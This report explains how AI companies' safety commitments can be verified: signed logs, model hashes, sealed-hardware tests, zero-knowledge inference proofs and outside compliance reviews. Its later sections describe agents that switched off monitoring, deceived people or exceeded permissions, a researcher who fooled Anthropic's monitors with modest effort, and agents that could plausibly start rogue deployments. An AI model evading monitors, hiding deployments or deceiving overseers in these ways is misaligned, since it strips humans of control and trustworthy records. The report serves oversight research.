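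Beshane built a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a policy, records each decision and returns a signed receipt. In its fast mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable, meaning it might not survive a crash. In two much slower modes, which performed almost identically, the prototype returns the receipt only after the operating system confirms that the record has reached the disk.

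| System | Time per event | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | 22 microseconds | The system has recorded the event |
| Kao | 28 microseconds | The system has hashed and signed the event |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds | The event is in the chain and waiting for the next root |
| Beshane, fast mode | 142 microseconds | The user has a receipt, but a crash could destroy the record |
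| Beshane, slower modes | 16,000 microseconds | The record is on the disk |

The prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second in its fast mode and about 242 in its slower modes. Extra workers didn't help, because records had to be added one at a time to keep the log in order. The typical wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to about 32 with eight. Building and signing a tree over 100,000 stored records took only 97 milliseconds, so the delay came almost entirely from the disk.

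These are a single researcher's measurements of a simple prototype on one computer, and another disk could give quite different numbers. Beshane also acknowledges that an earlier paper on the same system reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce. The basic trade-off doesn't depend on the numbers, because a system that confirms a record before storing it can't guarantee that the record will survive.

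For most safety commitments, it is practical to wait until each record is durably stored. If each of the invented developer's 10,000 sessions waited 16 milliseconds for this, the delay would total less than three minutes over the quarter. The developer should certainly wait when recording sign-offs and the loading of weights. Otherwise it could blame a crash for any missing record, and nobody could tell whether that was true. Recording every action of every AI agent is harder. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested *NovaFabric* with 314 machines, the part that receives the records lost none, but it never handled more than about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 27 seconds.

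### False entries, missing entries and stolen keys

A log that can't be altered unnoticed can still contain false records. If the invented safety officer writes that all 140 tests are complete when three are still running, the log will prove for years that she wrote this on 3 March, but not that it was true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges in describing *NovaFabric* that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check of the record will detect the falsehood. The log does make lying riskier, because the officer can't withdraw or soften her signed statement afterwards, and any reliable evidence from the test machines would contradict it.

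A partial remedy is to take records from more than one source. The test software could enter its own results, and the testers could sign separately from the officer. Requiring two signatures helps less than it appears to, because one person can hold two keys. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) goes further and has the other side keep the record. When an AI agent calls an outside service, the service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with independent witnesses. Neither the agent nor the company running it can falsify the receipt. This works best when somebody else owns the service, because if the hypothetical developer owned both the agent and the service, it could still falsify both records.

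Protecting a log from alteration doesn't ensure that every event is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* protects only the events that reach it, and explicitly doesn't aim for complete capture. In ten test scenarios, *NovaFabric* recorded all the calls to models and to the tools it was designed to follow, but it covered only about 65% of the types of evidence that the scenarios called for. It also drops events, under a stated policy, when its storage is full, so that recording never slows down the agent. Beshane's prototype instead stops if it can't write a record. Stopping is better for the few events that a promise depends on, because otherwise someone could get rid of evidence by overloading the recorder.

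Receipts from outside services can expose some missing entries, and so can the serial numbers and second records that a reviewer uses to test completeness. The lock on the hypothetical developer's servers would also help, because nobody could load the weights on those servers without making an entry. Staff couldn't use the model on Monday and wait to log the session until Wednesday, after the sign-off. But someone could still copy the weights to a machine without the lock. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program it ran, could make that easier to detect.

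An intruder who steals a signing key can sign any record. The intruder could even be an AI agent, since OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. A company can keep its keys in separate hardware that signs records without releasing the keys, though an intruder who controls the machine connected to it may still be able to request signatures. Outside copies limit the damage. An intruder who steals the key in June can't insert an entry into the March records unnoticed, because the witnesses already hold the March roots. Only what the company has logged since it last published a root can be altered undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that at one event a second, publishing a root every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds, and every 1,000 events about 17 minutes.

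If someone steals the company's signing key, new entries remain doubtful until the company discovers the theft and cancels the key. The company could also misuse this doubt by claiming that a thief signed an entry it regrets. That excuse would be hard to use if the rules required the company to report a stolen key promptly and treated signatures timestamped before the theft as valid.

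## Linking a record to the model that actually ran

A genuine test report can describe a model that nobody is using. The invented safety officer's sign-off of 3 March would look the same if staff had used a different checkpoint for the rest of the quarter. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). To solve this problem, someone has to show that the weights on the company's servers are the ones that were tested, and that those weights produced the replies users received.

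### What a model's hash identifies

The easiest method is to hash the weights. The testers' software hashes the checkpoint before a test, and the server hashes the model file it loads. Anyone with both hashes can check whether the files are identical. But an outsider must trust the server's software, because a dishonest company could hash the tested file and load another one.

Even an honest company will often have hashes that don't match. Further training changes the weights, and so does compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on fewer chips. A mismatch doesn't show how large the change was, because rounding the weights alters the hash as completely as swapping in a different model. When the hashes differ, the company has to test the new version or explain why the old results still apply. A well-written commitment would specify in advance how large a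 change requires new tests.

The same weights can also behave differently depending on how the company runs them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the precision, the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget among the things customers cannot check. Precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. The hidden prompt, usually called the system prompt, contains instructions that the company adds before the user's text. The reasoning budget limits how much the model can reason before it answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request under the tested system prompt might comply under another, and a model that fails at a dangerous task when tested with a small reasoning budget might succeed with a larger one.

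A useful record would contain a hash of the whole configuration, including the weights, precision, system prompt, settings, and any tools or classifiers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests something similar for an agreement between states. Developers would give an independent body hash commitments to all their checkpoints and to the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

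### Repeating a run

A reviewer who doubts the server's hash can run some of the recorded prompts through the tested model with the same settings and compare the new replies with the recorded ones. The company will rarely share its weights, so she will probably have to use the company's computers and trust whoever controls them. Each repeated reply takes about as much computing as the original.

Even if the company is honest, running the same model again on the same input can give a different reply. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. The company can deal with this by recording the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Rounding is a harder problem, because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds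 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

AI chips do such sums constantly, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a single changed token changes every later one. Software can keep the order constant. Thinking Machines, an AI company that uses such software for training, reports losing about 5% in efficiency, although a company serving millions of users might lose more.

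A reviewer could instead accept small differences in the model's internal values, but this leaves room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. In many tests, honest rounding differences were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter the model's output. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so the reviewer could tell the two apart. The paper adds that the attack would be hard in practice, because the company would have to work out the changes while the user waits for a reply. A completely different model would be easier to detect, since it would normally change far more than the last few digits.

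She may not need to repeat the whole run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company hashes all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a path through the network for the client to check. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the hashing took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took about 12 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB. Each check is fast but covers only a small part of the calculation, so it could miss an error elsewhere.

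### Running the tests in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. A secure chip measures the software that the environment has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this form of hardware attestation for safety tests where the company won't share its weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. It works as follows:

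1. The environment starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, creates an encryption key, and attests to both.
2. The company and the auditor check the attestation. The company then sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions.
3. The environment runs the tests and publishes the score in a signed statement, with hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
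4. When a user later sends a prompt, an environment loads the model only if its hash matches the one in that statement. It returns the reply with a signed statement linking the model, the score, the prompt and the reply.

This lets anyone who trusts the hardware confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tried it on a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It cost about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens compared with $0.12. The paper reports a lower figure of 21.7 times, but by its own prices that covers only the switch from a GPU to an ordinary processor. The sealed environment then more than doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues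 expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in support for sealed environments.

If a model is too large for the environment, the company can compress it in another sealed environment, which attests that the small version came from the large one. But this doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Part of the difference came from a shorter limit on the text it could handle. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop like this would make the model look safer than the version people use.

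The outsider also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack such environments, and the maker may have an interest in the outcome. Amazon, for instance, signed the White House commitments in 2023. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but a break-in at any one of them could expose the weights or the questions.

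AI companies have other reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic has described a system, meant to protect users' data and Claude's weights, in which the data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. A company that installed such servers for security would already have much of what it needs to prove which model ran.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. To use one with an AI model, the company publishes a fingerprint of the weights once and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if another model produced the reply.

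For years such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces proofs for about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for any one token.

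Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times as fast, though some of the gain may come from different hardware.

According to Help Net Security, the proofs still take about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. Someone checking a proof has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the company or a chip maker. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties with Lean, software that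 checks mathematical proofs, but does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

FlashProve avoids the rounding problem by using a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, but this makes it a slightly different model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared this version with 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic, and none matched its top choice at every token. Solberg's figures help explain this result. In one set of texts, the whole-number version preferred a different token from the ordinary model 6.8% of the time. If the differences are independent, a 100-token reply would match at every token less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.932^100 ≈ 0.0009). So a company that wants exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number version, and it should run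 its safety tests on that version too.

The proofs also cover less than a customer might assume. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, which Ticong reports causes no measurable slowdown. Solberg notes that a reply the company cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

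Solberg's own system proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The invented developer would reach that number in two quarters if it proved each of its 10,000 sessions a quarter. Solberg's system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

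Others claim further progress, but with weaker evidence. Song, an independent researcher, describes proofs that work with ordinary arithmetic and keep the system prompt hidden, but they took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. According to Infobae, the company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its results alpha.

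### Checking how a model was trained

A reviewer may also want to know how a company produced a model. The invented developer's promise depends on how many operations the training used, which a hash of the finished weights doesn't reveal.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, so that governments could check how models were trained. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove that it had led to the snapshot, and authorities would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. Curtis and Wyckoff explain that an inspector could repeat the training from the developer's records and see whether it produced the same snapshot. They also note that the scheme covers only large computing centres, may miss chips sold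 before it began, and does not stop people from copying a model trained in secret.

Jin and colleagues apply a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The company saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment repeats only those. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so if every block is correct and the edges match, the whole run is correct. The environment doesn't need to hold the whole model at any point, and the company can keep the weights hidden from the client.

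Recording lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. This overhead is small compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof, but storage could be a problem. Records for the larger model took up at least 179 GB for 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would take about 87,000 GB if storage grew in proportion.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much training the company altered. If it skipped half the steps for the smaller model, a client who checked 5% of the blocks would notice 99.3% of the time. If it changed a tenth of the weights in a single step, even a client who checked half the blocks would notice only 50% to 75% of the time. The client must keep its choice of blocks secret until it has all the hashes. It must also trust the maker of the sealed hardware and the published hash of the starting model.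 AFTUNE assumes that the client supplies the training data, but a reviewer checking an AI company's own model would not supply it.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are much further from practical use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex than producing a reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest of which took about 131 seconds to prove. But that time covers a single challenge of 512 tokens, and companies train their most capable models on trillions of tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute still depend on self-reports, because there is no technical method for verifying training.

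### Combining the methods at a model's release

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report that includes the results of its safety tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the card describes the system they are using or whether the test transcripts are complete. A proposal from August 2026 would deal with this in three steps:

1. The company includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that lets others repeat its replies exactly.
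2. It runs the system-card tests in a trusted execution environment. The complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation go into a record that nobody can alter.
3. It puts an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be held until a condition set in advance is met. The condition might be that public models already exceed this one on every risk the company tracks. Outsiders could then check the hash and the transcripts against the model itself.

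Before the release from escrow, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model behind the hash produced particular replies.

Escrow would let outsiders check everything without getting a dangerous model while it is still more capable than public ones. A check years later can't prevent harm, but a company that expects it has a good reason not to cheat. However, the stored copy is another target for thieves. Public models might also never catch up, for example if governments restricted them, so a company should probably agree to let inspectors test the copy in private after a fixed time.

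The first step alone would catch a common problem at the invented developer. Suppose that on 10 March its engineers compress the tested checkpoint, and staff use the compressed version in 4,000 of their 10,000 sessions. If the servers log the hash of each model they load, the reviewer will see a second hash and know that staff used an untested version. The developer may argue, perhaps correctly, that the two versions behave alike, but the claim that staff used the tested model is still false. The developer could have avoided this by compressing the model before testing it.

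If the developer had made its servers log the wrong hash, the reviewer could find out by repeating sessions. If 4,000 sessions were affected, ten random picks would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten were affected, she would have to repeat about 2,600 sessions for a 95% chance of including one. She would also need to know what staff typed, which the developer may have deleted to protect their privacy.

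Proofs could cover every session instead. If each session had 1,000 tokens, one GPU running at FlashProve's speed could prove all 10,000 sessions in about 25 hours, for around $50 at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, money would clearly not be the main obstacle. But the invented developer's model would probably be much larger than the one Anthropic tested, and an AI agent that works for hours produces far more than 1,024 tokens.

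The second step also has a loophole. The sealed hardware would attest to the transcripts of all 140 tests, but the developer could still run the whole set five times and publish only the results of the best run, unless it numbered every attempt in advance.

If all three steps worked, the developer would have proved only which computation ran. The 140 tests could still have been too easy, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-designed behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective.

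### Which methods are ready

The prototypes differ widely in cost, and most of the models are much smaller than the ones that safety frameworks are mainly about.

| Prototype | Whom an outsider must trust | Measured cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues: tests in sealed hardware | The hardware's maker | About 48 times the price of ordinary GPU use | 8 billion weights, compressed |
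| FlashProve: zero-knowledge proofs of replies | The mathematics and the checking program | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token |
| Solberg: proofs of whole replies | The mathematics and the checking program | 41 to 50 times the time of the calculation | 32 billion weights |
| Jin and colleagues: spot checks of fine-tuning | The hardware's maker | 11% to 36% more training time, plus storage and checks | 14 billion weights |
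| *zkLLMPoT*: zero-knowledge proofs of training | The mathematics and the checking program | About 131 seconds for one 512-token challenge, plus fingerprinting | 13 billion weights |

Scher and Thiergart expected in November 2024 that basic methods for showing that a tested model is the deployed one would probably be available soon. They doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as detecting code and data designed to fool a check that repeats part of a training run. These judgements concern rival governments, and checking a company that has invited a reviewer in should usually be easier.

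Zero-knowledge proofs have improved quickly since those estimates. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models' replies as increasingly plausible in the coming years. But Ticong reports that Anthropic labels FlashProve an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in commercial Claude services.

A company could start now by hashing its full configurations and logging them at every load. Scher and Thiergart also point out that greater access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. A reviewer inside the company could choose a server without warning, hash the weights on it with her own software, and run some of the safety tests there. She would learn which model that server was running that day, without waiting for new chips or faster proofs.

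## Carrying out an outside compliance review

In a third-party compliance review, someone outside an AI company checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because audits usually test compliance with a law and follow a more formal process. Most of the reviewer's work consists of agreeing with the company on what to check, reading documents, interviewing staff, testing a sample of records, and hearing the company's objections before she reports. She can also use signed logs and hardware attestation where the company has them.

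### The companies that promised a review

By mid-2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that an outsider would assess about once a year whether the company had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer might check whether the board received the chief executive's decision on a model's safeguards and the report behind it, but not whether the decision was right. Anthropic expected to revise the list of procedures, since nobody had reviewed a policy of this kind before.

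Anthropic retained the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 still includes a roughly annual third-party review of procedure. But the 2025 wording only required Anthropic to commission a review, not to name the reviewer or publish the findings, so the company could have complied without outsiders learning anything from the review. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that even the best outside assessments of AI still lacked features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

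Anthropic's current policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it went ahead with them. The outside expert comments publicly on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions, so the review mainly covers adequacy. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, can also request one.

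The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Internal teams know their own systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and a fresh view. Outsiders can confirm the company's tests, try different ones, or supply expertise the company lacks. This is a good argument for using both, since an outsider may not know which records to ask for, but it doesn't settle who should decide when outsiders come in. The Forum says its members, the companies being assessed, choose the timing and depth themselves.

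### Setting the scope and choosing the reviewer

The reviewer and the company first agree which promises, models, systems and dates the review covers. A narrow scope can make a true finding misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who finds that the flagship product is well controlled but never sees a riskier internal model. The auditor could also find that the public service is secure while the company protects the underlying model weights poorly.

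A reviewer who examines only the checkpoint that the testers used will miss the 4,000 sessions in which the invented developer's staff used the untested, compressed version. Her review should cover every model near the threshold, every machine that can load the weights, and any chips the developer rents.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of guarding secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI well but have less experience of guarding secrets, and none had conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared. Consultancies resemble the Big Four but have less experience of compliance reviews. Specialist AI audit firms tend to have weaker security, and security firms know less about how a company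 governs itself. Law firms are good at interviews and internal investigations. In many countries legal privilege protects what they learn, which may reassure the company but could also keep the findings from everyone else.

The paper's solution is to combine reviewers, for example by having an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor. This is sensible, though each firm may later blame the other for a missed problem. The comparison of reviewers is also a judgement based on what these firms usually do, because there was no record of how well they review compliance with safety frameworks.

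### Gathering the evidence

A company can save time by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by reviewing its own compliance first. The reviewer then works through documents, interviews and technical records. Homewood and colleagues expect each additional type of source to increase the reviewer's confidence, but also the cost and the risk of leaks.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to investigate each staff report of possible noncompliance, document the findings, and update the board every quarter. A reviewer could compare the reports on file with what the board received.

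Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if a review delayed a release. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff might also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. The company can reduce these problems by allowing private, anonymous interviews and explaining exactly what confidentiality agreements permit.

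An engineer at the hypothetical developer might mention in an interview that the model became much faster in mid-March. The reviewer would ask why, hear about the compression, and request the hashes that the servers logged. If the developer refused without a good reason, the reviewer should count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend and financial auditors already do.

The reviewer may also repeat some of the company's safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating them can reveal scoring errors, or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the result. But the reviewer may not be able to repeat tests that depend on secrets the company can't safely share.

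### How many records to check

A reviewer can rarely read everything, so she often has to sample. The chance that a random sample includes at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of records that break the rule and n is the number of records in the sample. Each record has a 1 − f chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the invented developer's 10,000 sessions broke the rule, a sample of 299 would include one with 95% probability (1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95).

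| Invented sessions that broke the rule | Chance that a sample of 299 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The last column assumes that she never draws the same session twice, so she needs 294 sessions in the second row rather than 299.

A clean sample is good evidence against widespread violations but weak evidence against rare ones. If all 299 sessions are clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all sessions broke the rule, but nearly 100 could still have broken it. If she notices only 80% of the violations she reads, she needs 373 sessions instead of 299 for the same confidence.

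The reviewer must draw the sample herself, after the developer has fixed the list of sessions. Otherwise the developer could steer her towards sessions without breaches. She can also pick suspicious records on purpose, such as sessions just before the safety officer's signature. These improve her chance of finding a breach, but she can't use them to estimate how common breaches are in the rest.

If a single exception breaks the promise, the reviewer has to check every record. The invented promise is of this kind, but software can do most of the checking in seconds, by comparing all 10,000 session times with the time of the signature and all 10,000 model hashes with the hash of the tested model. Sampling is more useful where someone has to use judgement, such as in deciding whether a session that the developer exempted as a test was really ordinary work. But one disguised session would still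 be a breach, so the reviewer should either read every exempt session or state in her report that she checked only some of them.

### Grading the company and hearing its reply

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to grade compliance. One is to grade each sentence of the framework directly, as pass or fail, or with a middle grade for partial compliance. This is cheap and easy to understand, but two reviewers could read a vague sentence differently.

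A reviewer can grade specific controls. If the company has promised to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include having two named staff monitor it and a quarterly review of the threats. The company or a firm it hires usually writes the controls before the review, so the reviewer should first check whether the company could pass them all and still break its promise.

A maturity scale grades how well a process works, from improvised to excellent. For example, a company might promise to forecast when its models will cross a threshold. At the lowest of five levels, it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is a common target, it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues think grading of this kind goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

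Some promises may be impossible to grade. If the invented developer had deleted its access logs for early March, the reviewer could not tell whether anyone used the model before the signature. She should record that claim as undetermined, because a pass would reward the developer for deleting the evidence.

Before publication, the company needs a chance to correct factual errors, but it should not be able to influence the conclusions. Suppose the invented developer shows that 500 of the 4,000 sessions were authorised tests of the compressed version. The reviewer should reduce the count to 3,500. If the developer also sends new results showing that the compressed version is as safe as the original, she should check and report them but leave the grade unchanged.

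A reviewer who wants the company to hire her again may grade too generously. Using several reviewers may help, and so may choosing a reviewer who does no other business with the company.

### The report and what follows it

The company may publish nothing, announce only that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues compare the announcement with practice in the nuclear industry, where an operator can disclose that its peers reviewed a plant while the findings stay confidential. It is better for the reviewer to write any summary, since readers may suspect the company of leaving out bad news.

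Brundage and colleagues want reports to state their scope, their reasoning and the conditions under which their conclusions hold. The conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. For example, if a report found no problems with one of the invented developer's models, that conclusion would lapse as soon as engineers compressed the model again.

A failed review may have no consequences, or the company could agree to delay certain steps, such as a release, until it has fixed the failures in key areas or in every area. Homewood and colleagues suggest defining the key areas and the delayed steps before the review, when the company doesn't yet know how a failure would affect it. But their version has a serious loophole, because the company could choose which findings it agrees with. A better rule would let someone else decide disputed findings.

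The reviewer then has to return to check whether the company fixed the problem. At the hypothetical developer, she could ask an engineer to try loading a newly compressed model and see whether the servers block it. She should also check sessions since the last review, because the developer may have made the fix months after promising it.

If a company can choose the date of each review, it may choose one when everything looks good. A yearly review prevents this, but staff may behave better only around the expected date. If a release triggers the review, that better behavior comes when it matters most, although the review might delay the release. Serious incidents are another sensible trigger. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases of agents misbehaving, or at least to review the company's investigation.

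Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Charters, minutes and similar documents | Procedures and staff interviews as well | Daily operations and technical records as well |
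| Grading | The framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key outsiders | A summary, with details for key outsiders |
| After a failure | No delay | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

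They think that leading companies could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist one would prove very little. An accountant who reads the hypothetical developer's charters and board minutes will probably not discover the compressed model, and the public would learn only that a review took place. With the middle package, she might discover the model if the right engineer mentioned it. With the comprehensive package, she could find it in the server logs without relying on anyone to be candid.

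### Four levels of assurance

When a report finds no violations, readers need to know how thoroughly the reviewer looked for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that the company's safeguards are poor.

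| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, log samples, computing records and staff across the company | Negligence; favourable results that the company selected | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
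| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous work; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; surprise inspections and hardware attestation | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; chips compromised before delivery |

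Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone, but AAL-4 might one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

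They estimate very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. If major investment began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain.

An AAL-1 auditor could test the invented developer's model but would have to take the developer's word that staff used the same one. An AAL-2 auditor would check that herself. She would need AAL-3 to be confident that the developer had counted every training run, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her.

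### METR's review of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 reviewed risk rather than compliance, but it shows how much an outsider can learn with unusual access. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

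According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed what the agents could do using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

To judge whether agents would attempt harm, METR relied mostly on real incidents, the companies' own red-teaming and the incentives that training created. It gave little weight to tests of a model's tendency to misbehave. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

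To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR also found that the most advanced models still had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks.

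METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Some of this evidence came from self-reports. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If that was false, the case for monitoring the reasoning is weaker. The conclusion about hiding also assumes that the company investigates. When the Hugging Face attack happened two months later, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents.

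### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

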